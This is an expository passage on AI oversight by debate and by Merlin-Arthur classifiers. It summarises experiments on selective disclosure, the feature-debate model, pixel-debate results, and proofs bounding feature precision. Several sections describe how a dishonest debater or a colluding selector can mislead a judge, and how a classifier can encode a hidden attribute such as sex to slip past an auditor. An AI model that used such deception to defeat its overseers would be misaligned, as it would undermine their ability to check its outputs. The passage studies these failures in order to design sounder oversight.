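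Reassigning a small part of the exposure does less damage. If a tenth of the weight of each empty slot moves to the studies on display, the average in the example becomes about 5.27. When results can take more values, each side also hides moderately favourable studies so that the extreme ones receive more weight. The panel could compensate by giving one side a larger share, but the right share depends on the fraction of results above the mean. If that fraction varies with the truth, no share the panel fixes in advance is right in every case.

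The panel faces a similar difficulty when the two organisations have different kinds of evidence. The side whose results stray further in its favour should get less than half of the exposure. In one of Cao and Sun's examples, the true value is either 4 or 6, and that value determines which side's results are more widely scattered. Equal exposure leads to an estimate of 4.3 when the true value is 4 and 5.7 when it is 6. If 6 is 80% likely, the best fixed division gives the upward side about 61% of the exposure and reduces the expected squared error by about a third, but can't eliminate it.

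Even when selection causes no bias, it reduces precision. If results are spread evenly over a range centred on the true value, the variance of the estimate in a large pool is 25% higher than with full disclosure. The panel also has to register every study in advance, verify each result, and prevent an organisation from splitting one favourable study into several entries.

### How sceptical are people?

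The sceptical judge and the naive judge are idealisations, and in experiments most people fall between them. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a simple game where a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this fairly accurately, and those who expected receivers to be more lenient withheld more.

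When senders in the experiments in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* could disclose two attributes instead of one, they disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they revealed only one. Receivers did not become more suspicious. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, Esponda and Vespa (2015) designed a decision problem in which anyone who understood sample selection could easily correct for it, and found that essentially nobody corrected for it optimally.

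Farina and colleagues tested their urn game on 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Each student played 30 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a new partner every round, and learned after each round what the sender could have shown. Each group played with one combination of *K* and *N*. Receivers stated a probability between 0 and 1, and a more accurate answer gave them a better chance of a reward. The researchers analysed the last 15 rounds.

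When senders could show every ball they had, they showed about two thirds of them, fewer than the theory predicts. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they filled at least 95% of the available places, mostly with favourable balls. More than half of the senders followed the theoretical strategy in at least 80% of rounds.

Receivers adjusted for the sender's choice of evidence, but not enough. When the sender had one ball and showed an A, the average estimate was 82%, which is correct for a ball picked at random. When he had 50 balls and showed an A, the average estimate fell to 64%, although the ball would be worthless as evidence if every sender showed his best one. Given how senders in that group actually behaved, receivers' estimates were about 10 percentage points too high. When a sender could have shown everything but showed nothing, receivers overestimated by 10 points if he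 had one ball and by 15 if he had three.

Some senders were more honest than the theory assumes. Farina and colleagues call them deception-averse. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but often their worst when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. Among senders who could show three of 50 balls, 17% behaved this way and earned 51 points per round on average, compared with 65 for those who followed the theory. These senders made the evidence more informative than predicted, but receivers failed to use much of the information:

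| Balls shown, at most | Correlation in theory | Possible, given what senders did | Achieved by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

These students earned about $30 for a session, so an overseer would be unwise to count on similar honesty from an advocate with more at stake. The receivers' errors are also a reason to be cautious about schemes that assume complete naivety. Cao and Sun cite this experiment and the one by Jin, Luca and Martin in support of their model, but acknowledge that both found too little scepticism rather than none. Farina and colleagues can explain their receivers' errors with a mixture of fully sceptical people and fully naive ones. An overseer who draws her judges from such a mixture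 can't apply one correction to all of them.

A duty to disclose, the usual legal remedy, would have changed little. Farina and colleagues simulated a rule that forced senders with one ball to show it. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before, and rose to 0.34 if their estimates became correct on average. The rule stops dishonest senders from hiding bad balls, but also stops deception-averse senders from hiding misleadingly good ones. With larger pools, requiring senders to fill every place would hardly matter, because they already fill almost all of them.

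Letting receivers see more balls had a much larger effect, but only when the pool was small. With ten balls, raising the limit from one to three increased the correlation that receivers achieved from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, the same change did not improve it.

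## When does a debate over revealed features reach the right answer?

In a feature debate, two opponents may only take turns revealing true features to a judge. Each can show the judge what the other leaves out, but an equal limit on both sides can make a lopsided case look balanced. Kovařík and Carey use their model to work out when such a debate reaches the same judgment the judge would make with full information, and how far off it can be otherwise.

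### The rules and the best answers

Every question in the model has a true answer between 0 and 1, which can be a probability, or 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two debaters announce answers *a*₁ and *a*₂. A coin flip decides who starts, and each debater then reveals one feature per round for *N* rounds.

The judge is selection-naive but starts with correct probabilities for all possible worlds. Her final belief, *b*, is the average true answer over the worlds that match the revealed features, with more weight on likelier worlds. Debater 1 then receives

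|*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|

and debater 2 loses the same amount. If the debaters answered 0.8 and 0.3 and the judge ends at 0.6, the first is 0.2 away and the second 0.3, so the first gains 0.1. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because the judge can check one feature per debate. If a debater lied about a feature, the opponent would ask her to check it.

A higher belief never hurts the debater with the higher answer, so he tries to raise it, and the other tries to lower it. Let *l* be the final belief if the debater who wants it low speaks last, and *h* the final belief if the debater who wants it high speaks last. Speaking last is never a disadvantage in this game, so *l* is at most *h*. The coin flip makes *l* and *h* equally likely, so each debater wants an answer with the smallest average distance from them.

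If *l* is 0.4 and *h* is 0.7, an answer of 0.5 is 0.1 from one and 0.2 from the other, an average of 0.15. An answer of 0.6 also averages 0.15, but 0.8 averages 0.25. All answers from *l* to *h* are equally good, and any answer outside that interval is worse. If the true answer is 0.6, optimal debaters may therefore give an answer that is off by as much as 0.2. In general, with *f(w)* as the true answer, the largest possible error is

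max(|*l* − *f(w)*|, |*h* − *f(w)*|).

### How many rounds are enough?

If the true answer depends on at most *N* features, *N* rounds are enough. Either debater can reveal all of those features without the other's help, so the judge reaches the true answer whatever the opponent does. Both *l* and *h* then equal *f(w)*, and the truth is the only optimal answer.

By this rule, the bank's loan decision needs ten rounds, one for each check. In practice it needs fewer, because the honest debater only has to reveal a sufficient subset, either six passes or five failures. Suppose an applicant has seven passes and three failures, and the judge thinks each unseen check is equally likely to be a pass or a failure. After the third round, the opponent has no failures left to reveal and spends his turns on irrelevant facts.

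| Rounds | Passes shown | Failures shown | Judge's belief that approval is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 100% |

The first three rounds make the judge less accurate than she was before the debate, because they reveal as many failures as passes. A longer debate is therefore not always better, unless it is long enough for one side to finish its case.

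In this example, stopping one round early leaves the judge at 75%. Kovařík and Carey prove that the result can be much worse. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, an *N*-round debate can have an error of 1, the largest possible, in the worst world, and for some questions the average error is 1/2.

### Hard questions

Some questions are unfair because one side needs many more features than the other. Imagine a true report that five independent coincidences happened, each with a prior probability of 1%. In a four-round debate, the honest debater can prove four of them. The opponent reveals irrelevant facts, and the judge still gives the fifth coincidence, and therefore the whole report, a probability of 1%. With one more round, the honest debater could have proved the fifth coincidence and raised the report's probability to 100%.

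This is an AND question, like the safety checklist. Kovařík and Carey make the error exactly 1 by requiring each feature to have a value that the judge initially gives zero probability. The error is this large only because the missing feature seemed so unlikely. If each part of the report had been as likely as a coin landing heads, the judge would have ended at 50%.

Parity questions are hard for both debaters. Suppose the lamp from the earlier example is on when an odd number of its *N* + 1 switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Neither debater can reveal all the switches alone, and either can keep the judge at 50% by revealing something else. Both debaters then do best by answering 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whether the lamp is on or off.

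Parity can also make the judge's belief swing back and forth. Suppose there are ten switches, each with a 1% chance of being on, but all ten happen to be on. The judge starts with a 9% belief that the lamp is on. When she sees one switch that is on, she assumes the rest are probably off, and her belief jumps to 92%. A second switch lowers it to 7%, and a third raises it to 93%. In a four-round debate, the last speaker can reveal either another switch or an irrelevant fact, and so choose whether she ends up thinking the lamp is probably on or probably off.

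A debater can also waste the opponent's time. For example, the question might be whether an AI agent stayed within its instructions, and its log might show that it opened a restricted file. The agent had written permission, but such permission is rare, so a judge who sees only the log entry will conclude that the agent broke the rules. The honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the permission, so ten such incidents take him ten turns. If each explanation takes three documents, he needs 30 turns while his opponent needs ten. He could reveal a permission before the opponent mentions the file, but that takes a turn too. Kovařík and Carey compare this to stalling until the judge runs out of patience and accepts her first impression.

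### A test that needs no answer key

In both the swinging lamp and the restricted files examples, the result depends on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey propose using this to detect failing debates. If both answers lie between *l* and *h*, the debater who speaks second gains |*a*₁ − *a*₂|, which can be as much as *h* − *l*. The true answer is at least half of *h* − *l* from one end of the interval, so the largest possible error is at least that big. An overseer who doesn't know the true answer can still run the same debate in both orders and compare the results. If the second speaker can win by 0.6, optimal debaters may give an answer that is off by at least 0.3.

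A large gap between the judge's final answers under the two speaking orders is a reason to distrust a debate, but the absence of a gap is no reason to trust it. In the debate about the five coincidences, the judge ends at 1% whoever speaks last, and with evenly balanced switches she always ends at 50%. The order doesn't matter in the loan debate either, even after three rounds, when she is furthest from the truth. The model also leaves out the advantage that first impressions can give the first speaker in real debates.

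### Independent evidence

People often weigh the pros and cons of a decision, such as which car to buy, as separate pieces of evidence. Kovařík and Carey model this with a hidden fact, such as whether a car is reliable. The features are independent given that fact, so someone who already knew whether the car was reliable would learn nothing about one feature from the others. The true answer in such a debate is the probability of the hidden fact given all the features.

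Bayes' rule takes a simple form here. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Each feature multiplies the odds by a number that shows how much likelier the feature is if the car is reliable than if it isn't. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the judge can add up the evidence:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*₂ₙ

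where each *e* is the strength of one revealed feature. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. One bit in favour doubles the odds, and one bit against halves them.

Each debater does best by revealing the strongest features on his own side. The order of speaking makes no difference, so *l* equals *h* and there is only one optimal answer. The error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the two sides' unrevealed evidence.

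For example, suppose four features are evidence that a car is reliable, worth 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits, and two are evidence against, worth 3 and 0.5 bits. Many other features are irrelevant, and the judge starts at even odds. A judge who saw all the evidence would end up at 5 − 3.5 = +1.5 bits, or a 74% probability that the car is reliable.

| Rounds | Bits shown for | Bits shown against | Balance | Judge's belief | Unused for, minus unused against |
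|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 33% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 41% | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 59% | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 74% | 0 |

A judge who only has to say whether the car is more likely reliable than not would be wrong after one or two rounds and right after three. The irrelevant features help the side that runs out of evidence first. Without them, the opponent would have to reveal one of the supporting features in the third round, and the judge would reach +1.5 a round earlier.

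The judge can be right after seeing very little if the evidence each side has yet to reveal is equally strong, but she can be badly wrong if one side's case consists of many weak points. A hundred features worth 0.1 bits each outweigh two features worth 3 bits each by 4 bits, which makes the hidden fact 94% likely. But after ten rounds she has seen one bit for it and six against, so she thinks it is 3% likely. Theevidence she has seen doesn't favor the stronger side until round 61.

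If both debaters reveal their strongest features first, the judge can also estimate how much she might be missing. In the car example, the second round adds 1 bit for and 0.5 against. If she knows that only six features matter, two are still hidden, and each is worth at most 1 bit for or 0.5 against. The full balance must lie between −1.5 and +1.5, so either verdict is still possible. In the third round, the opponent reveals something irrelevant, which shows that he has no relevant features left. The one hidden feature can then only help the other side, so the verdict is settled before she has seen everything. Kovařík and Carey use this kind of reasoning to end debates early. But the payoffs they use depend only on the final belief, which gives debaters no reason to start with their strongest features, so the rules would have to require this order.

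All this depends on the features being true. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) also add up log-odds, but let the debaters send messages that nobody checks. They show that such a debate always has an equilibrium in which the messages are unrelated to the truth and a rational judge ignores them. Some debates of this kind do help judges, but competition between the debaters doesn't guarantee it.

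### Features of declining importance

A short debate can also come close to the truth if a few features matter much more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey study this in a version where each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. The first digit shows whether the value is in the lower or upper half of its range, the second narrows it to a quarter, and so on. They assume the first feature can change the answer by at most *L*/2, the second by at most *L*/4, and feature *i* by at most *L*/2ⁱ.

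Either debater can then limit the error by following a fixed plan. He reveals a digit of feature 1, then a digit each of features 1 and 2, then a digit each of features 1, 2 and 3, and continues in this way. After *n*(*n* + 1)/2 rounds, he has revealed *n* digits of the first feature, *n* − 1 of the second, and so on down to one digit of feature *n*. What remains unknown about each of these features can change the answer by at most *L*/2ⁿ⁺¹, and all later features together can change it by at most *L*/2ⁿ. The total error is at most

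*L*(*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹

which is about 0.19*L* after ten rounds and 0.006*L* after 55.

Kovařík and Carey state the result more simply, as an error of at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋ after *N* rounds, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. Their proof supports this formula for long debates but not for very short ones. After one round, for example, the formula gives a maximum error of *L*/2, but the error can come close to 3*L*/4 if the true values seemed very unlikely in advance.

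The judge or the designer needs to know a limit on how much each feature can change the answer, but the particular weights aren't important. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) find a related condition for debates in which one side makes claims about the evidence. If a conclusion depends on a claim that two thirds of the published papers support it, checking a few papers will probably expose a false claim. But if it depends on support from 50 of 99 papers, a single bad paper could overturn it, and the opponent may have to check all 50.

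### A judge who plans for selection

Kovařík and Carey's judge doesn't account for the debaters choosing which features to reveal. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how much a judge can gain by setting rules that do. In its example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist's answer and eight support the other's, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. Each economist may present four examples, and the politician checks that they are genuine.

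Both economists can easily find four examples. If all the examples are equally strong, a judge who adds up the evidence gets a tie and learns nothing, although one economist has 28 examples left and the other has four.

The economist with more examples has more to choose from, and the politician can set rules that reward this. Heckett and Conitzer mention a rule of preferring examples from countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to find four that fit the rule.

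The politician gets the best results by randomly marking about 0.45% of all possible sets of four examples for each economist and publishing the list. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and for each pair of marked sets the politician randomly chooses the winning economist in advance. An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four, of which about 162 will be marked. An economist with eight can form only 70, and usually none will be marked. If each economist knows what the other could present, this method picks the one with more examples at least 99.99% of the time. If they don't know, the politician can instead publish a random ranking of all the sets and choose whoever presents the higher-ranked one. The economist with eight examples then wins only about 70 times in 36,030, or 0.2%.

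These rules measure how many examples each side has, not how good they are, so eight careful studies would lose to 32 poor ones. The politician must also commit to the rules in advance, and the list covers about 65 million possible sets for each economist. For debates in general, Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any rule would always pick the right side is NP-complete. But their example shows that the four-to-four tie comes from how the judge reads the evidence, which is enough to tell the two sides apart under suitable rules.

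### Debates over pixels

An experiment in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) inspired the feature debate model. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels, four or six in total, to a judge that could not see the rest of the image. They could reveal only pixels that were part of the writing. One debater always argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained on randomly chosen pixels and did not retrain for the debates, so it was selection-naive. The debaters were search programs that played close to optimally because they tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could check the judge's output during the search.

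In one version, the liar had to name a digit before the first move, and the judge chose between that digit and the correct one. In the other, the liar did not name a digit and won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong ones.

| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on random pixels, choosing among ten digits | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest wins, liar not committed, judge choosing among ten digits | 59.7% | 74.4% |
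| Honest wins, liar committed, judge choosing between two digits | 85.2% | 88.9% |

In their summary, Irving and colleagues compare the first row with the last, a rise from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. But the judge had ten options in the first row and only two in the last. The second row is a fairer comparison with the first, and it shows that debate adds 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

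The last row is still a good result for the honest debater. For each image, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. If every lie had an independent 50% chance, the honest debater would win all nine games on only one image in 512. Committing to one lie is harder for the liar because every pixel it reveals has to support the same false digit, whereas an uncommitted liar can wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels suit.

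Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving second. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when the liar moved first but 67.4% when the liar moved second, a gap of 14 points. With four pixels, the gap was 17 points. When the liar had to commit, the gap shrank to about three points in both cases. Here, the honest debater lost more often in the debates with the larger order effect, as Kovařík and Carey's test would suggest.

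Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could not reveal background pixels. An honest debater could have proved that a digit wasn't an 8 by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rules excluded that evidence. More rounds might not have helped, since the rules would still have excluded the most useful features.

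Comparing debate with random pixels also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from having an opponent, since any selector who picks informative pixels might beat a random choice. *my personal research agenda version 1*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, includes an experiment that tests selection with and without an opponent. It divides images of handwritten digits into 36 squares and lets the judge see only a few of them. With a single adviser, who looks for whichever digit and squares will most convince the judge, accuracy is already about 90% of what a classifier achieves on the full image, perhaps because the true digit is usually the easiest to argue for. This share rises to about 95% when an opponent may choose half of the squares.

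Later studies with images depart further from the original game. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) uses a debate to explain a classifier's output. Two agents argue for and against the output using features from inside the network, and each agent may interpret the same feature differently. The resulting explanations matched the classifiers' behaviour better than those from conventional methods. They therefore help people understand a classifier, but not check whether its label is right.

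In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), pairs of models that could see an image argued before a language model that could not. Each debater defended its own answer, and they debated only the questions on which they disagreed. On these questions, the four models were right 30.7% to 55.0% of the time on their own. The judge was right 46.5% to 59.9% of the time when it questioned one model, and 58.6% to 60.5% of the time when it heard a debate. Debate improved most on questioning a single model when that model was weak. With the strongest model, the gain was only 0.6 points. The judge had to rely on the debaters' descriptions of the image, which, unlike revealed pixels, can be false, so these results don't show how well it would have done with features it could trust.

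## Can the quality of revealed features be guaranteed by measurement?

A feature debate lets a judge see evidence from both sides, but an overseer can't tell from the outcome how good that evidence was. One measure of quality is precision, or how reliably a feature indicates its class. Features with high precision are good evidence even for a judge who knows nothing about the selector.

The precision of a single word in film reviews is easy to estimate by counting, but a large piece of a photograph will probably occur only once in a dataset, so counting doesn't work. Some researchers instead use a generative model to fill in the hidden part, but Wäldchen and colleagues describe how this can fail. If ships in the data are always on water, the model will generate water around any ship. A classifier that recognises only water will then give the right answer, and the ship will appear to be enough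 to determine the classification.

The Merlin-Arthur classifier is a game between three programs. Its results on ordinary test cases give a lower limit on the average precision of the features, without requiring a model of the data.

### How a hostile selector breaks a code

The names come from a type of interactive proof in complexity theory. Merlin is a helpful selector who sees the whole case and shows Arthur a few features to lead him to the right class. Morgana is a hostile selector who shows features of the same case to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur must classify the case from those features alone, without knowing who sent them, and may answer "don't know".

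Suppose Merlin and Arthur have developed the code for boats and islands, in which a patch of sea means "boat" and a patch of sky means "island". Morgana can send a patch of sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". After enough of these mistakes, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Since he can't tell who sent a patch, he also answers "don't know" to Merlin, and the code stops working. Merlin has to switch to features that Morgana can't find in the other class, such as part of a hull.

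Completeness is the share of cases that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features. Soundness is the share in which Morgana fails to make him name the wrong class, so his answering "don't know" counts as a success. Both measures are calculated separately for each class, and the lower figure is used. With the original code, completeness is 100% and soundness is zero.

### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues first consider a perfect Morgana, who finds a misleading feature whenever one exists. Let ε_M be the share of cases in which Arthur fails, with either selector, when he plays as well as possible against her. They prove that Merlin's features determine the class with certainty within some subset of the data containing at least 1 − ε_M of the cases.

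To see why, suppose we remove every case in which Arthur fails. No patch that Merlin shows for a remaining boat can then appear in a remaining island. Arthur answers "boat" when he sees the patch, so Morgana could use it to mislead him about any island that contains it. Arthur would fail on that island, so it would already have been removed.

A perfect Morgana is possible when the records are small. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven entries from a census record with 14, so a computer can try them all. But the theorem doesn't cover precision on the full data, where the features can be worthless.

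Wäldchen and colleagues show this with 14 pictures in two classes of seven. In class A, six pictures show one fish each, all different, and the seventh shows six different fruits. In class B, six pictures show one of those fruits each, and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B. This works for the 12 pictures with a single item and fails for the two with six, which are also the only ones where Morgana can mislead Arthur. Completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or about 86%.

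Yet every fish and every fruit appears in one picture of each class, so each feature has a precision of 50%. A judge who sees a trout and doesn't know Merlin's rule learns nothing about the class. With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six of each, completeness and soundness would rise to 99%, but precision would stay at 50%.

The trick works because the fish are spread across several pictures in class A but are all in one picture in class B. A trout appears in one sixth of the class A pictures that contain fish and in all of the class B pictures that do, so its share in class B is 6 times its share in class A. Asymmetric feature correlation, written κ, generalises this ratio. For a given set of features and a given class, each picture in the class that contains any of the features is assigned the highest ratio among those it contains, and these values are averaged. κ is the largest such average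 for any set of features and either class.

### From test results to a lower limit

The second theorem allows all three players to make mistakes:

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| precision | Average precision of the features Merlin shows |
| ε_c | Completeness error: how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features, in the worse class |
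| ε_s | Soundness error: how often Morgana makes Arthur name the wrong class, in the worse class |
| κ | Asymmetric feature correlation of the data |
| α | Morgana's success rate divided by Merlin's, among cases containing a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur |
| B | Size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller |

The argument is easiest to follow when the classes are equal in size and Morgana is as successful as Merlin. At least 1 − ε_c of the boat pictures contain a feature with which Merlin gets Arthur to answer "boat". At most ε_s of the island pictures contain one, because otherwise Morgana would succeed more often. The presence of at least one of these features is therefore good evidence of a boat, and the odds against a boat are at most ε_s to 1 − ε_c. A single feature can be weaker evidence than the group, as the trout was, but κ limits the difference, so the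 odds are at most κε_s to 1 − ε_c. The fraction in the formula converts these odds into a probability. The formula also subtracts ε_c, because Merlin's features may be worthless when he fails.

Suppose both errors are 5% and α and B are 1. If κ is 1, precision is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05/1.00 = 0.90. If κ is 6, it is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.30/1.25 = 0.71. If κ is 16, the lower bound is 0.49, which is no better than chance. The bound depends on κ and α only through the ratio κ/α, so a Morgana who succeeds half as often as Merlin weakens the guarantee as much as doubling κ would.

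The limit on precision also implies a minimum amount of information that the features carry about the class. Learning which of two equally common classes a case belongs to provides one bit of information. A precision of 0.90 guarantees that the features carry at least 0.53 bits on average, and a precision of 0.71 guarantees only 0.13.

The guarantee concerns an average, so some features can be much worse. An average precision of 0.90 implies only that at least half of Merlin's selections have a precision of 80% or more. The errors are also estimates. With 1,000 test cases per class, 95% confidence requires adding about 4.7 percentage points to each error, which lowers the guaranteed average precision from 0.90 to 0.81.

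The test cases must also resemble the cases the overseer will meet. If boats are always on water in the test data, water has high precision as a feature there but low precision elsewhere. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that a selected feature is probably either informative or misrepresented in the data, so a feature that makes no sense to the overseer can be a sign of a biased dataset.

### What nobody can check yet

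Completeness and soundness are simple to measure, but κ is not. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of features in a single case. If the features are fixed-size patches of an image, that number is roughly the number of pixels. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and with errors of 5%, a κ of 784 would make the guarantee worthless. If any set of pixels can be a feature, the number of features grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

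Wäldchen and colleagues argue that a high κ would seldom matter in practice, because Merlin and Arthur would have to find features that exploit it and also work on test cases neither had seen in training. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) supports this argument with a proof. In the proof, Merlin and Arthur collude to use features with the lowest possible precision while keeping completeness and soundness high. If they could always find such features efficiently, they could also efficiently find the most densely connected group of a given size in any network, which is impossible unless P = NP.

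Approximate solutions are hard to find too. Wäldchen measures deception by how far average precision falls below 1. Under a further conjecture about dense networks, no efficient method can always come within a factor of about *m*^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, where *m* is the number of possible features. But even with 100 million features, *m*^(1/8) is only 10, while the greatest possible deception can be on the order of *m* times the amount inferred from the test results.

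He also points out that these results are worst-case. Training a classifier is also hard in the worst case, but people routinely do it in practice. In the fish and fruit data, the deceptive strategy is easy to find. The proof therefore makes large-scale deception less plausible but doesn't give an overseer a value of κ for the formula.

The other unknown is α. Morgana must be about as good as Merlin at finding the features he uses, though she doesn't need to find every misleading feature. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case where she can't be. Each picture in one class has only a few non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed total. For each of these pictures, the other class has one with the same pixels hidden among many others. Merlin can show all the non-zero pixels of the sparse picture, and Arthur checks the total. To mislead Arthur with a picture from the other class, Morgana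 would have to find a group of pixels with the right total, which is an NP-hard problem. Soundness looks excellent because her search fails, even though the same pixels are present in both classes.

Wäldchen and colleagues expect such extreme differences to be rare in real data. They suggest that an auditor of a company's hiring software could run her own Morgana against it and then inspect Merlin's features for race or sex. For this to work, her Morgana needs as much computing power as the company's Merlin. Otherwise, the company could pass the test with worse features.

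### Hiding "sex" in census records

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a developer could use the game to conceal discrimination. They took US census records with equal numbers of men and women, removed marital status and relationship, which are closely linked to sex, and trained the players to accept only men. Merlin could show one entry per person, and in some versions showing "sex" incurred a penalty.

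Without Morgana, a moderate penalty for showing "sex" led Merlin to encode it by showing education for men and weekly working hours for women, and Arthur continued to discriminate successfully. When training also required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing "sex" despite the penalty. A higher penalty made him hide it, but accuracy then fell to 0.45, about chance level, so the discrimination stopped.

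For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks on the same task and penalised them when an explanation method highlighted "sex". For each of six popular methods, a network learned to identify men and women with about 98% accuracy while the method gave little weight to that entry. Networks without access to the entry reached only 75%.

When the researchers put marital status and relationship back, though, Merlin and Arthur reached 71% completeness even with the high penalty and the soundness requirement, mostly by using relationship. This is consistent with the theorem, because relationship is informative about sex. But an auditor who looks only for the word "sex" would miss the discrimination, and someone has to decide which substitutes are unacceptable.

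### Comparing the limit with actual precision

To test the formula itself, Wäldchen and colleagues needed data simple enough for them to measure precision directly. They used pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, and searched the collection for other images containing the pixels Merlin had selected. One set of pixels from a 4, for example, appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s.

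They calculated the limit assuming that κ and α made little difference. It was always below the measured precision, which is evidence for the assumption on these digits but not on other data. The limit was close to the measured value when Merlin could show many pixels, but far too low when he could show very few, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. Completeness is measured only on the worse class, so giving up on one digit ruins the guarantee even if the other digit's features are excellent.

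The limit was also too low when Merlin was a neural network and Morgana was a search program. Merlin had to apply what it had learned in training, while Morgana could run a new search on each test image. The guarantee is therefore more cautious when the hostile selector has the advantage. If the helpful selector has it, the guarantee is unreliable unless the overseer adjusts α.

Blocking codes makes the judge less accurate when it can see very little. In a version with five digits and no Morgana, Arthur made few mistakes even with small selections, because the choice of pixels encoded the answer. With Morgana, the code disappeared and Arthur made more mistakes on small selections.

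### Earlier games and the comparison with debate

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had also used hostile selectors. It has three players for each class: a helpful selector that shows evidence from cases in the class, a hostile one that shows evidence from other cases, and a verifier that accepts or rejects the evidence. When applied to reviews, the method selected text that matched what people would choose. The paper's theory covers a simplified scenario. According to Wäldchen and colleagues, it assumes that features are independent and that selectors choose each one without looking at the rest of the case, and it gives no numerical limit.

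*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied when such a game converges to perfect completeness and soundness. Wäldchen and colleagues object that no perfect strategy may exist when the judge can see only a few features, as in their own experiments. Their formula does not require perfect players, so a developer can stop training at any point and measure the errors.

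Anil and colleagues also merged the two selectors into one that argues for a randomly chosen class. With ten classes, it argues for the right one only a tenth of the time. The Merlin-Arthur design keeps the helpful selector separate, so Arthur can always use it after training.

Wäldchen and colleagues show that debate, which also has a hostile selector, doesn't offer the same protection when the judge can learn a code. In a version of their example, each case consists of two neighbouring whole numbers, and the judge must decide whether the odd or the even one is larger. Seeing only a 3 doesn't help her, because the other number could be 2 or 4. But suppose the honest debater always reveals the smaller number, and the judge assumes that the smallest number she has seen is the smaller of the two. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the opponent can reveal only the 3 again or the 4, and neither changes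 her answer. She is always right, although the number she relies on is worthless as evidence by itself.

Arthur would fail here because he has to judge each selector's features separately. Morgana could show him the 4, and he would conclude that the other number was 5. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's debates has no such code because she ignores how the debaters choose features. A judge who trains alongside the debaters might develop one, and her success rate would then be a poor measure of the quality of the features.

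### From pixels to concepts

A few pixels may have high precision and still mean nothing to a person. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2025) therefore uses concepts instead of pixels in the game. A separate program first describes the picture as a list of concepts, and Merlin and Morgana choose from that list. This method classified large and logically complex images better than the pixel version did.

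The overseer now has to trust the program that names the concepts, because neither selector checks its output. The guarantee is also harder to test. Many of these programs describe a picture with finely graded numbers that rarely repeat exactly, so nobody can count how often a selected concept appears in each class. Turan and colleagues use the theory as motivation and do not measure it, and they acknowledge that κ and α "cannot in general be estimated from data".

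### Language models that answer from documents

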